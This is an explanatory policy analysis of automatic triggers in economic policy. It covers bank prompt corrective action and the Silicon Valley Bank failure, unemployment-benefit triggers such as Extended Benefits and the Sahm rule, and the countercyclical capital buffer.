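Another 25 banks failed without ever being in the three lowest categories. They included Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings and loan association. The median loss for this group was 29.1 percent of assets, almost the same as for the failed banks that had been in those categories. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that going through prompt corrective action lowered losses by 1 to 3 percent of assets, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

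This comparison probably understates the rule's benefits, because it covers only banks that failed and misses any banks that stayed safe because of the rule. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, which is the effect Buol and Vaughan expected from a closure rule. Officials also said that the 90-day deadline helps state supervisors resist pressure to wait and gives buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which raises their bids.

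However, the deadline can make it harder to rescue a bank that is still viable. Some officials and industry representatives pointed out that investors may refuse to put money into a weak bank if closure could soon wipe out their investment.

The categories were meant to give supervisors time to act before closure, but many banks passed through them too quickly. Of the 270 that failed, 108 were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when they first triggered the rule. Nearly half of the 270 failed after two quarters or less in the lower categories.

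### Why capital gives a late warning

Banks can be slow to record losses on bad loans, so their reported capital lags their actual condition. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property were 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.0 percent at healthy ones. A year later the figures were 8.7 and 2.2 percent. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

GAO built a statistical model that used bad loans, earnings, liquidity and unstable funding as well as capital. With data from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20 percent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without first triggering the rule, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks.

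Supervisors often identified troubled banks well before they failed. About 82 percent of 252 failed banks had been on a supervisor's watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Supervisors had legal power to act before capital ran low, but many used it late or not at all. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share fell to 22 percent for later failures.

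An automatic trigger based on these lists would have produced many false alarms, though. At the end of 2009, the FDIC's list of problem banks had 702 names, and 157 banks failed during 2010. Even if all 157 were on the list, 545 of the listed banks, or 78 percent, did not fail that year. Such a list could reasonably trigger a ban on dividends but not closure, because a dividend ban does limited harm to a sound bank.

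### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 while it still counted as well capitalized. Like the thrifts of 1980, it had put short-term deposits into long-term, fixed-rate assets, mostly bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its earnings and capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature.

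At the end of 2022, the bank's parent company had about $212 billion in assets and $16 billion in equity. Its unrecorded losses on these bonds were about $15 billion. Ignoring taxes, subtracting these losses from both figures would have left equity at about 0.5 percent of assets, well below the 2 percent closure threshold.

On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, roughly a quarter of its deposits. California's bank regulator closed it the next day. Banks report their capital to supervisors every quarter, and the law allows regulators 90 days to close a bank, so the trigger would have been too slow for a run like this even if capital had begun to fall.

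Discretion had also failed by then. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, blamed the bank's managers but also found that its own staff had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was. When they did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to get them fixed. The bank had also faced looser capital and liquidity requirements than the very largest banks. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's judgment that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have saved it.

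More than 90 percent of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. The FDIC normally has to close a bank in the way that costs its fund least, which can mean losses for uninsured depositors. On March 12, federal officials promised to protect every depositor. They used the systemic risk exception, which lets the FDIC spend more when following the usual rule would endanger the wider financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president.

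The exception did not keep the bank open or save its shareholders, but it weakened large depositors' reason to avoid risky banks. Officials had also used it in the 2008 crisis, including for Citigroup, and some people GAO consulted in 2011 already thought large banks were more likely than small ones to get help or extra time. The exception is hard to use for a small bank because so many officials must agree, but officials still used it within days when they feared a wider run.

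### Looking for an earlier trigger

GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider additional triggers, higher capital thresholds, and thresholds adjusted for each bank's risks. Of the 29 regulators, researchers and industry experts it surveyed, 23 wanted the system changed.

A higher threshold would be simple, but it would still rely on reported capital. Closing the example bank at 4 percent instead of 2 would give the insurance fund about $20 million more protection against a possible loss of $265 million. This would help much more if early closure stopped losses from growing, as it probably would have in the 1980s. The law also limits how far regulators can raise the threshold. According to the FDIC's copy of the statute, it must be at least 2 percent of assets and, above that floor, no more than 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio, or 2.6 percent when that minimum is 4 percent.

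Kane and Yu would close a bank, or make it raise new capital, when the market value of its assets no longer exceeded the value of its debts. This would catch unrecorded losses on bonds and loans. But most loans have no market price, so they had to estimate their values from expected payments, using assumptions about things like how quickly borrowers would repay. A bank facing closure would dispute those assumptions, and the public could not easily check them.

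Counting unrealized losses on bonds avoids most of this difficulty, because many bonds have market prices. However, a bank that can keep its depositors may never need to sell its bonds, and a bond that has lost value because of higher interest rates still pays in full at maturity. A rise in rates would also cause losses at many banks at once. In 1982, a market-value rule would have required supervisors to close or recapitalize a large part of the thrift industry, including some thrifts that later recovered.

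Share prices are public and change every minute, but they reflect what investors expect supervisors to do. Suppose a bank's shares are worth $2 if supervisors leave it alone and $10 if they force it to fix its problems, and the law requires them to act when the price falls below $5. If investors expect action, the price stays near $10, so the trigger does not fire, supervisors do nothing, and the shares are worth only $2. If the trigger led to closure instead, investors would have a reason to sell as the price neared the threshold, as in the magnet effect. A share-price trigger also could not cover the many small banks that have no publicly traded shares.

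Several regulators told GAO that banks with sudden cash shortages often failed without triggering the capital-based rule, so a liquidity trigger might have caught some of them. But if depositors could see a bank's liquidity ratio, they might rush to withdraw before it reached the threshold, as investors in money market funds did in 2020. Keeping the ratio secret would reduce that danger but make it harder to tell whether supervisors were following the rule.

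The 1991 law required numerical standards for a bank's asset quality and earnings, so that supervisors would act before capital fell. In 1994 Congress dropped the requirement for numbers and let regulators decide how to use the standards. GAO later concluded that this left supervisors with about as much discretion as they had before 1991. Regulators also tried in the 1990s to measure how heavily each bank's lending was concentrated in risky areas, but found no method reliable enough.

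The FDIC told GAO in 2011 that triggers not based on capital seemed more likely to have unintended consequences. In 2013 regulators raised some of the capital ratios that define the categories, but by June 2015 they had not added any indicator other than capital, according to GAO. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reports that after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve said it would reconsider its liquidity and stress-test rules for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. In FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024), a manual for bank examiners, the closure threshold is still tangible equity of 2 percent of assets.

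## Automatic fiscal stabilizers and unemployment benefits that switch on by formula

The 1991 bank law takes effect when a bank's capital crosses a threshold, but much of a government's response to a recession works without one. People who lose income owe less tax and may qualify for benefits, with no new decision needed. Economists call these taxes and benefits automatic stabilizers. GAO's *Economic Downturns* (2025), a report to Congress on how to design them, distinguishes stabilizers that adjust on their own from those that a trigger starts or enlarges. In the United States, the first kind includes unemployment insurance, food assistance (SNAP), Medicaid (health coverage for people on low incomes), and the taxes that raise nearly all federal revenue.

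Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and pays $200 of it in tax. She loses her job and claims unemployment benefits, which in most states replace half of a person's wages up to a maximum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026). If she receives $500 and pays $50 of it in tax, her after-tax income falls from $800 to $450. She has lost $1,000 in wages but only $350 in after-tax income, so taxes and benefits have absorbed 65 percent of the loss. In Mississippi, where the maximum benefit was $235 a week in July 2025, they would absorb about 41 percent. In most states her benefits run out after 26 weeks. She then has no income from wages or benefits, and the government absorbs only the $200 she no longer pays in tax.

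GAO cites simulations by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in which stabilizers offset an average of 60 percent of shocks to household disposable income in 23 member countries. The United States was near the middle of the range. These figures cover only household income, and companies also cut investment in a recession, so a 60 percent offset doesn't mean the recession is 60 percent shallower.

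Two European programs show how continuous support can work. In Britain, a low-income benefit called Universal Credit falls by 55 pence for every £1 a recipient earns. If earnings drop by £400 a month, the payment can rise by £220, and the benefits department gets wage data from the tax agency in real time. Germany pays companies to cut hours instead of jobs, covering 60 percent of the net pay that workers lose, or 67 percent if they have children. Between February and April 2020, unemployment rose from 3.3 to 3.5 percent in Germany and from 3.5 to 14.8 percent in the United States. The comparison exaggerates the difference in lost work, because Germans on shorter hours still count as employed. A study of Italy found that subsidies for shorter hours can also keep workers in weak companies.

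Expectations mostly help these programs. Workers who expect benefits have less reason to cut their spending when a recession looms, whereas investors who feared a withdrawal gate pulled their money out of funds early. But GAO sees a risk that state governments will save less for a downturn if they expect federal money.

### Thirteen or twenty more weeks

A 1970 law created Extended Benefits, which adds weeks of unemployment benefits in a state when its unemployment rate crosses a threshold. The federal government and the state each pay half. The program uses two indicators. The insured unemployment rate is the share of insured workers who are claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. The total unemployment rate is a three-month average from a monthly survey and includes jobless people who receive no benefits.

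| Trigger | Threshold | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for every state | Insured rate of 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years | 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate of 6% | None | 13 |
| Optional | Total rate of 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same period of either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Part of the same option | Total rate of 8% | Same as above | 20 |

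When a state no longer meets any of its triggers, payments stop for everyone, including people who have used only some of their extra weeks.

The thresholds are high. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber point out in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that national unemployment did not cross 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months into the recession. Many states have also declined the more sensitive triggers. Only 10 had the total-rate trigger before the pandemic (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, 2021). Having to pay half the cost of extended benefits probably discourages states from adopting it. When the federal government temporarily covered the whole cost during the pandemic, 13 states adopted the trigger but arranged for it to expire when the federal money ended.

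### Benefits that stop while unemployment stays high

The comparison with earlier years, known as the look-back, can end benefits in a state where unemployment has not fallen. This can happen in a state that has only the compulsory trigger if its insured unemployment rate was 3 percent for several years, then rose to 5.5 percent and stayed there.

| Year of high unemployment | Insured rate | Average of the previous two years | Rate needed for benefits | Extended Benefits |
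|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 3.0% | 5.0% | On |
| Second | 5.5% | 4.25% | 5.1% | On |
| Third | 5.5% | 5.5% | 6.6% | Off |

By the third year, the look-back compares one year of high unemployment with two others. A state whose rate stayed at 6 percent would need to reach 7.2 percent that year to keep its benefits, so it would lose them too unless it had adopted the optional 6 percent trigger, as 37 states had by April 2021. The look-back tests whether unemployment is rising, but someone who has been out of work for seven months needs help whenever unemployment is high.

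The look-back exists mainly because states found it costly and difficult to adjust weekly claims for the seasons, a problem they could avoid by comparing January with earlier Januaries, according to research that Bell and colleagues quote. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014) recounts that a federal advisory council recommended in 1994 that triggers not use such comparisons, because they made benefits start too late and end too early. Congress kept the comparisons, though after the 2007–2009 recession it let states look back three years instead of two until the end of 2013.

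The longer look-back only delays the problem. If a state's total unemployment rate rises from 5 to 9 percent and stays there, the normal rule ends benefits in the third year, because the state would then need a rate of 9.9 percent to qualify. With a three-year look-back, the third year is still compared with the year at 5 percent, so benefits continue until the fourth year.

The insured rate's second flaw is that since 1980 it has excluded people on Extended Benefits. When a worker uses up her regular benefits and moves to the extension, the rate falls even though she is still unemployed.

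During the pandemic, Extended Benefits ended in much of the country while many people were still collecting them. Minnesota's program began in May 2020 and ended on December 19, after the official insured unemployment rate, which leaves out people on benefit extensions, had fallen to 4.80 percent. Bell and colleagues calculate that the rate would have been 7.41 percent with those people included, and that this broader rate was rising. More than 25,000 Minnesotans collected Extended Benefits in the final week. Over 300,000 people had been collecting them in the 33 states and territories where the program ended this way between the fall of 2020 and April 2021. Many could move to a federal emergency program that Congress renewed at the end of December, so the trigger's failure did less harm than it would have done without that program.

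### Nine emergency programs

Congress has created temporary unemployment benefits in nine recessions since 1958, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). Seven of these programs came after the 1970 law meant to make extensions automatic.

| Program | Timing |
|---|---|
| 1958 and 1961 | After the recession ended, before unemployment peaked |
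| 1971 | After the recession ended |
| 1974 and 1982 | Near the end of the recession |
| 1991 | Eight months after the recession ended, eight months before unemployment peaked |
| 2002 | After the recession ended, before unemployment peaked |
| 2008 | Seven months into an 18-month recession |
| 2020 | Late March, as weekly claims jumped from about 200,000 to over 6 million |

Part of the delay comes from not knowing that a recession has begun. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, waits for reliable data and often announces a recession three months or more after it started. But the table overstates how late Congress was for people who had lost their jobs, because unemployment usually keeps rising after output starts to recover. A program that begins after a recession ends can still arrive while jobs are getting scarcer, though it is too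 late to counter most of the fall in output.

Keeping emergency benefits going has been harder than starting them. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues count seven lapses between 2002 and 2012, and another at the start of 2021. In January 2014, the maximum extension dropped from 67 weeks to none all at once. In 2020, a $600 weekly supplement ended in July, and Congress did not pass a new one, of $300, until late December. President Trump used disaster-relief funds to cover six of the weeks in between.

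Even a short lapse in a program can interrupt benefits for months. In December 2020 Congress renewed two expired programs within days, but some 185,000 Californians whose benefits had run out could not claim again until March, according to Bell and colleagues. State agencies' old computer systems take a long time to reprogram.

### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed a faster trigger in 2019. It signals the start of a recession when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months.

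Suppose the lowest three-month average in the past year was 3.6 percent, and the last three monthly rates were 3.8, 4.1 and 4.4 percent. Their average is 4.1 percent, which is 0.5 points above the low and meets the rule's condition. Unemployment is still well below the 6.5 percent that Extended Benefits would require. Averaging keeps one odd month from triggering the rule, but it also delays the trigger, so the latest monthly rate is already 0.8 points above the low.

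Sahm intended the rule as a trigger for sending money to households, not mainly as a forecast. GAO found that it would have started payments near the beginning of each of the last three recessions. But economists chose the rule by looking at past recessions, so its fit with them is weaker evidence for it than a correct signal in a new recession would be.

In July 2024 the Sahm rule reading reached 0.53, only 0.03 percentage points over the threshold, or about 50,000 people in an American labor force of about 170 million. It stayed above 0.5 through September and fell to 0.43 in October. Fortune (2025) reports that no recession followed, and partly credits interest rate cuts by the Federal Reserve. If that is right, the rule may have picked up a real slowdown that policy then stopped, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the cuts.

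If Sahm's plan had been law, the government would have sent payments that summer. The cost of a false alarm depends on the program attached to the trigger. A lump sum for most households costs nearly as much in a false alarm as in a recession, but extra weeks of unemployment benefits cost much less in a false alarm because few people need them when jobs are easy to find. A sensitive trigger is therefore easier to justify for unemployment benefits than for general payments.

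The Sahm rule reading came close to the threshold again in November 2025, at 0.43. An economist quoted by Fortune expected it to cross if unemployment stayed at 4.6 percent for another month. Instead, the reading fell to 0.35 in December and 0.27 by February, according to *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* (Sahm, 2026), which uses figures as first published.

The Sahm rule indicator was 0.00 in September 2026 (Sahm, *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, 2026). Unemployment was 4.2 percent that month and 4.1 percent in October (*US labour market regains ground as job growth surges*, 2026), then 4.0 percent in November (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026), which averages 4.1 percent. Since the monthly rate had not been below 4.1 percent between March and October, the indicator's November reading works out at zero or slightly less.

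The real-time series has no value for October 2025 because the federal government had shut down and the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not conduct that month's unemployment survey. A shutdown happens when Congress fails to agree on spending, which is the kind of deadlock that automatic aid is supposed to avoid. Any trigger that uses the survey, including one for income support tied to job losses from AI, needs a fallback for a missing month.

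### National or state unemployment

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that the national Sahm rule predicted further increases in a state's unemployment more reliably than a separate rule for each state, even though state rules seem better suited to recessions that reach some states earlier than others. In the six months after the national rule fired, a state's unemployment rate rose by at least another percentage point in about half the cases and never fell. In the six months after a state rule fired, the rate often stayed the same or fell, even when they raised the state threshold to a full percentage point.

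State unemployment rates are hard to estimate in real time, so a jump may disappear when statisticians revise the data. The national rule also missed few of the steep rises that state rules caught. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues therefore prefer the national rate for an early trigger. Because the national rule is triggered so rarely, its good record comes from very few recessions, each counted once for every state. However, state data would still be noisy even with a longer record.

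GAO has designed a trigger that combines both levels. It would raise the federal share of Medicaid costs after two consecutive months in which 26 states had a lower percentage of people with jobs, averaged over three months, than a year earlier. An error in one state's estimate could affect the trigger only if the count was already near 26. GAO published the formula in 2011, but Congress had not adopted it by February 2025.

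Canada calculates a three-month average unemployment rate for each of 62 regions every month and uses it to set how long unemployment benefits last, how much they pay and how many hours of past work a claimant needs. The rules in force when a worker files apply for her whole claim, so a noisy reading can affect new claimants but can't suddenly take benefits away from existing ones, as it can under Extended Benefits.

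### Would a formula have done better than Congress?

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues also simulated 18 possible rules for extending benefits, each combining three choices. They built artificial work histories that matched American employment data, then worked out who would have received benefits between 2001 and 2015, which covered two recessions and their aftermath.

- A national Sahm trigger gave everyone who ran out of regular benefits no extra weeks, 26 or 52, for a period of six months.
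- State unemployment then determined further extensions, using one, three or four levels.
- When a state dropped below a threshold, people already on the extension either lost their remaining weeks at once or kept them.

| State unemployment rate | One level | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | None | None | 13 weeks |
| 6.5% | 26 weeks | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 7.5% | 26 weeks | 39 weeks | 39 weeks |
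| 8.5% | 26 weeks | 52 weeks | 52 weeks |

The comparison used two measures, the share of long-term unemployed people who would have had benefits and how weak the job market was when people received them. Congress's improvised extensions did better on the second measure than any rule that cost about the same. They covered roughly as many people as the four-level rule without a Sahm trigger, but paid out more of the money when unemployment was high and vacancies were scarce. Adding a Sahm trigger never improved a rule's result on the second measure.

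The result challenges the view that Congress always acts too late, but the measure penalizes early triggers. The Sahm rule triggers benefits when unemployment is low and starting to rise, so some are necessarily paid in a fairly good job market. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Early payments may be worth more than later ones to a worker who loses her job in the third month of a recession, or to an economy in which spending is about to collapse, but the simulation did not include either advantage.

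It also didn't measure how lapses affected people whose payments stopped. Congress's record in two recessions is weak evidence of what it would do in a third, and Chodorow-Reich and colleagues warn that past behavior doesn't guarantee future performance. They also point out that people can plan their spending and job search better under a known rule.

### The "Recession Ready" proposals

In 2019 two research groups, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth and the Hamilton Project, published *Recession Ready*, a book of six plans for making aid automatic. Two of the plans would expand infrastructure spending and cash assistance for poor families in downturns, according to Equitable Growth's summary, *Improving automatic stabilizers to combat U.S. economic recessions*. Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic ‘triggers’* explains how the other four would start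 or stop.

| Plan | Aid | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm | Direct payments to individuals | Starts under the Sahm rule; repeats yearly while unemployment is 2 points above its level at the first payment |
| Hoynes and Schanzenbach | 15% higher maximum food benefits | Starts when national unemployment is high; ends when food prices have caught up |
| Fiedler, Furman and Powell | A larger federal share of state health-care costs | Starts when a state's unemployment is 1 point above a low level for that state |
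| Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese | Up to 60 or 73 weeks of unemployment benefits in total | Starts at 9% or 10% state unemployment |

The health-care plan avoids the look-back flaw while still adjusting to each state's normal conditions. It finds the level that the state's unemployment rate was below for a quarter of the past 15 years. If this is 4.2 percent, federal support rises when unemployment passes 5.2 percent. Three bad years are only a fifth of the record, so they hardly change the threshold.

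The plan for food benefits raises the maximum by 15 percent and holds it there until ordinary yearly increases for food prices would have brought the old maximum to the same level. The extra help therefore phases out without any family's payment being cut. At 3 percent inflation, this takes about five years. If food prices rose by 10 percent a year, it would take about a year and a half, however high unemployment was.

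In The Hamilton Project's *Unemployment insurance and macroeconomic stabilization*, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese also propose abolishing the look-back and having the federal government pay for all Extended Benefits. Full federal funding would remove a state's main financial reason to refuse the sensitive triggers, but it would also give states less reason to prepare for recessions themselves.

In early 2021 Equitable Growth urged Congress to use such formulas, rather than fixed dates, to end pandemic benefits. One bill would have phased out extra benefits only when average unemployment was below 5.5 percent both in the state and nationally, and the national rate had been falling for two months. Congress chose a date instead, and the programs ended in September. GAO notes that the number of households without enough to eat rose steadily from October. Other things were changing at the same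 time, so this doesn't show how much of the rise the cutoff caused.

### Cost, work and control

Automatic aid raises spending and lowers tax revenue when the economy is weak. GAO expects federal debt to reach its historical high of 106 percent of yearly national output by 2027 and 200 percent by 2047, but it found that stabilizers do not drive long-term debt because their cost falls again in good years. Stabilizers can also recover some of their cost by supporting the economy. Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, estimated that a dollar spent on extending unemployment benefits added $1.64 to economic activity, close to the top of the range for the policies he compared.

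Budget rules make automatic programs look more expensive than improvised ones. Suppose Congress spends $100 billion on emergency benefits in every recession. If it passed a permanent rule that spent the same amount, the Congressional Budget Office would count the expected cost as new spending, because it compares proposals with current law, which includes no future emergency programs. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that automatic extensions would cost almost no more than what Congress has done in practice.

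That reply assumes that a permanent rule would replace emergency programs. After 1970, Congress passed seven emergency programs on top of Extended Benefits, which is permanent. A better trigger would give Congress less reason to add more, but the saving isn't certain.

GAO estimates that fraud cost unemployment programs between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023. A new program for self-employed people was especially vulnerable to fraud because at first applicants only had to state that they qualified. Supporters of automatic aid argue that agencies could set up checks before a crisis instead of during one. This is a good argument against improvising, but even the regular program's estimated rate of improper payments, which include honest mistakes, has been above 10 percent in 17 of the last 20 years. Sending more money through it automatically would probably increase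 the losses unless states first improved their systems.

Longer benefits may also lead some people to search less hard for work. Some studies of whole economies find that this effect is large and others that it is small, according to Equitable Growth's *Unemployment insurance might increase unemployment, but only slightly*. Part of any rise in measured unemployment comes from people who keep looking for jobs when they would otherwise have given up.

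*Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. It uses five decades of data to compare states where benefits lasted for different lengths of time under similar conditions because the states had chosen different Extended Benefits triggers. Extensions had a substantial effect on unemployment when benefits were short, but a minimal one when benefits were already long, as in the 2007–2009 recession.

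This weakens the work-incentive objection to adding weeks of benefits late in a deep recession, but strengthens it for an early trigger such as the Sahm rule, which would usually extend benefits from their ordinary length while jobs were still fairly easy to find. The effect could be larger in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina, which offer as few as 12 weeks in good times.

One objection to triggers is that Congress gives up control by committing money before anyone knows what the next crisis will look like. In 2020 Congress paid benefits to self-employed workers, whom ordinary unemployment insurance excludes, and no existing trigger would have done that. Equitable Growth replies that Congress can always change or override a trigger, and calls triggers "a backstop, not a replacement, for legislative action". It also argues that automatic aid would free Congress to deal with whatever is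 new about a crisis.

A trigger changes what happens when Congress deadlocks, even though Congress can override it at any time. Emergency benefits with an end date stop unless the House, the Senate and the president agree to renew them. Representative Don Beyer counted 13 such renewals during and after the 2007–2009 recession, each needing 60 votes in the Senate. If benefits end by formula instead, they continue until the formula ends them, unless the same people agree to stop them sooner. A minority can then no longer let benefits lapse by withholding its votes, or win anything in exchange for them. For supporters this is the main attraction of a trigger, and for opponents it is a loss of control that the possibility of an override doesn't restore.

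### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The tax and spending act of July 4, 2025, barred states from paying certain federal unemployment benefits to people who had earned more than $1 million in the 12 months used to decide eligibility. This affects so few people that it hardly changes unemployment insurance as a stabilizer. The act's changes to SNAP and Medicaid matter more. It applied SNAP's work requirement to more adults and created one for many adults on Medicaid. Such requirements are hardest to meet in a recession, when these programs are supposed to reach more people. GAO's report, completed a few weeks earlier, had listed the option of suspending SNAP's work requirements for adults without dependents during downturns.

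The triggers for Extended Benefits did not change. The Congressional Research Service reported in July 2026 that no state had paid these benefits for any week of unemployment since April 2022.

The U.S. Senate bill *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* would switch on Extended Benefits when a state's total unemployment rate averages at least 5.5 percent over three months. Its test for starting benefits does not compare that rate with rates in earlier years, so a state could qualify in its third year of high unemployment as easily as in its first. As of July 2026, bills to modernize unemployment insurance were still proposals.

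## The countercyclical capital buffer and why regulators raise it late

Governments can borrow to pay for extra unemployment benefits once a recession has begun, but banks find it much harder to raise money after their losses start, so they need to build up capital beforehand. The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) is extra capital that regulators may require in good times and release in bad ones. The Basel Committee, a group of supervisors that sets international standards for banks, designed it after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2019), the standard took effect in stages between January 2016 and January 2019.

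The buffer, like Plosser's plan for American interest rates, works by guided discretion. A formula gives a recommended rate, but national officials can set a different one.

### What the extra capital is for

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones, and must have capital worth 10 percent of that, or $10 billion. In a boom, officials add a buffer of 2 percent, so the bank needs $12 billion. It then loses $2 billion in a recession. If officials remove the buffer, the bank's remaining $10 billion meets the requirement and it can keep lending. Without the earlier buffer, it would have only $8 billion left and would have to find new capital or shrink its risk-weighted assets by a fifth, to $80 billion. If many banks shrank their assets at once, sound companies would lose access to credit and the recession would get worse.

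A bank may also let its capital fall below a buffer that officials have left in place, and the penalty is a limit on dividends and similar payments rather than closure. But banks hesitate to do this because they don't know how supervisors and investors will react, according to Döme and Sigmund's *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (2025), a study published by the Austrian central bank. Banks are more willing to keep lending when officials openly release the buffer.

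The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives this steady flow of credit as the buffer's main aim. A higher buffer may also restrain a boom by making loans more expensive, but the Committee treats that as a side benefit.

Each bank's buffer rate is an average of the rates in the countries where it lends, weighted by how much it lends in each. If 60 percent of its lending is in a country with a 2 percent buffer and 40 percent is in a country with none, its rate is 1.2 percent. Foreign banks have to apply a country's rate to their lending there, up to 2.5 percent, so a regulator can raise the buffer without simply shifting lending to foreign banks.

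### From credit to a buffer rate

The Committee's guide has three steps.

1. Add up the debts of households and non-financial companies, whoever lent the money, and divide by national output (GDP).
2. Estimate the long-run trend of this ratio and subtract it from the actual ratio. The difference, in percentage points, is the credit-to-GDP gap.
3. Convert the gap into a buffer rate.

The trend comes from a standard statistical tool called the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If y is the ratio in each quarter and g is the trend, the filter chooses the values of g that make this sum as small as possible:

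Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first part grows when the trend moves away from the actual ratio, and the second, which is weighted by the number λ, grows when the trend bends. If λ is zero, the trend follows the ratio exactly and there is never a gap, while if λ is very large, the trend is almost a straight line. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles, but the Committee chose 400,000 because credit cycles last much longer. It also uses a one-sided version of the filter, in which the trend for each quarter depends only on data up to that quarter.

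The guide is zero until the gap reaches 2 points. From there to 10 points, it equals 0.3125 × (gap − 2).

| Credit-to-GDP gap | Buffer the guide implies, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 2 points or less | 0% |
| 4 points | 0.625% |
| 6 points | 1.25% |
| 8 points | 1.875% |
| 10 points or more | 2.5% |

The Committee chose the gap because it performed best in tests on past crises. Share and property prices tended to fall back towards their trends well before a crisis, so a guide based on them would have released the buffer too early. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, gave a good warning before 2008, but in the American data a guide based on them would have set an even larger buffer before the mild recession of 2001.

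Officials must calculate the credit-to-GDP guide and disclose it regularly, but they need not give it a dominant role in setting the buffer. They should also explain what information they used. The Basel Committee concedes that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". When officials raise the buffer rate, they normally give banks up to 12 months' notice, while a cut takes effect immediately.

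### Late by design

Even officials who followed the guide exactly would raise the buffer late. Döme and Sigmund put the delay in credit and output data at up to 6 to 12 months, and the notice period can add another 12. Suppose the gap passes 2 points in January and widens by 3 points a year. The first increase based on that reading might take effect 18 to 24 months later. By then the gap would be 6.5 to 8 points, and the guide would imply a buffer of 1.4 to 1.9 percent. The buffer in force would still be close to zero. The Committee recommends reviewing the rate every quarter to reduce this risk.

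The gap can also widen because output falls, even if credit has not grown. Suppose credit is 150 percent of output and its trend is 148 percent, which gives a gap of 2 points and a buffer guide of zero. If output falls by 4 percent while debts stay the same, the ratio rises to about 156 percent. The trend barely changes, so the gap grows to about 8 points and the guide rises to nearly 2 percent during a recession. The Committee tells officials not to follow the guide in such a case. A fully automatic version would need an escape clause for it.

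Revisions cause smaller errors of the same kind. If statisticians later revise output up by 2 percent, a ratio of 150 percent becomes 147 percent. That lowers the guide by up to 0.9 percentage points, more than a third of its range.

After a boom, the trend can be too high because the filter treats part of the boom as normal growth. Suppose credit climbs from 100 to 150 percent of output and then falls to 135 percent, by which time the trend might have reached 150 percent. Credit could then grow by 17 percent of output before the guide recommended any buffer, even though it was already well above its level before the boom. Gaps in Europe between 2015 and 2023 averaged about −21 points, which suggests this problem may have been widespread.

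The economist James Hamilton has argued that the filter can create patterns that aren't in the data and is unreliable at the end of a series, where officials need it most. Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman tested his proposed alternative and found it no better for measuring credit gaps.

A measure of total credit can also miss a boom in one sector. The Committee therefore allows a separate buffer for a single kind of lending, such as home loans.

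Despite these flaws, the guide would have given a useful warning before 2008. Döme and Sigmund calculate that it would have indicated positive rates in 2005 and 2006 in most of the countries the crisis hit hardest, including the United States, Britain, Ireland and Spain. By the end of 2006, banks in the European Union would have needed about €287 billion of extra capital, more than the roughly €240 billion that governments there later spent supporting financial institutions.

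The comparison somewhat overstates how well the guide would have worked. The Committee chose its thresholds in 2010, when it already knew which countries had been in trouble. Döme and Sigmund call their figure an upper bound, because it assumes that banks had no spare capital to count towards the buffer. The figure is also a total across countries, although a French bank's buffer would not have covered an Irish bank's losses. If banks had been given a year's notice, the amount in force at the end of 2006 would have been closer to the €235 billion that the guide implied a year earlier. But the worst of the crisis came in 2008, so even a buffer that was a year late would have been in place by then.

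### Zero in America, two cancelled increases in Britain

When the pandemic began in March 2020, only about a dozen European countries and Hong Kong had a buffer above zero in force. Germany had announced a rate of 0.25 percent in 2019 but withdrew it in March 2020, before it took effect.

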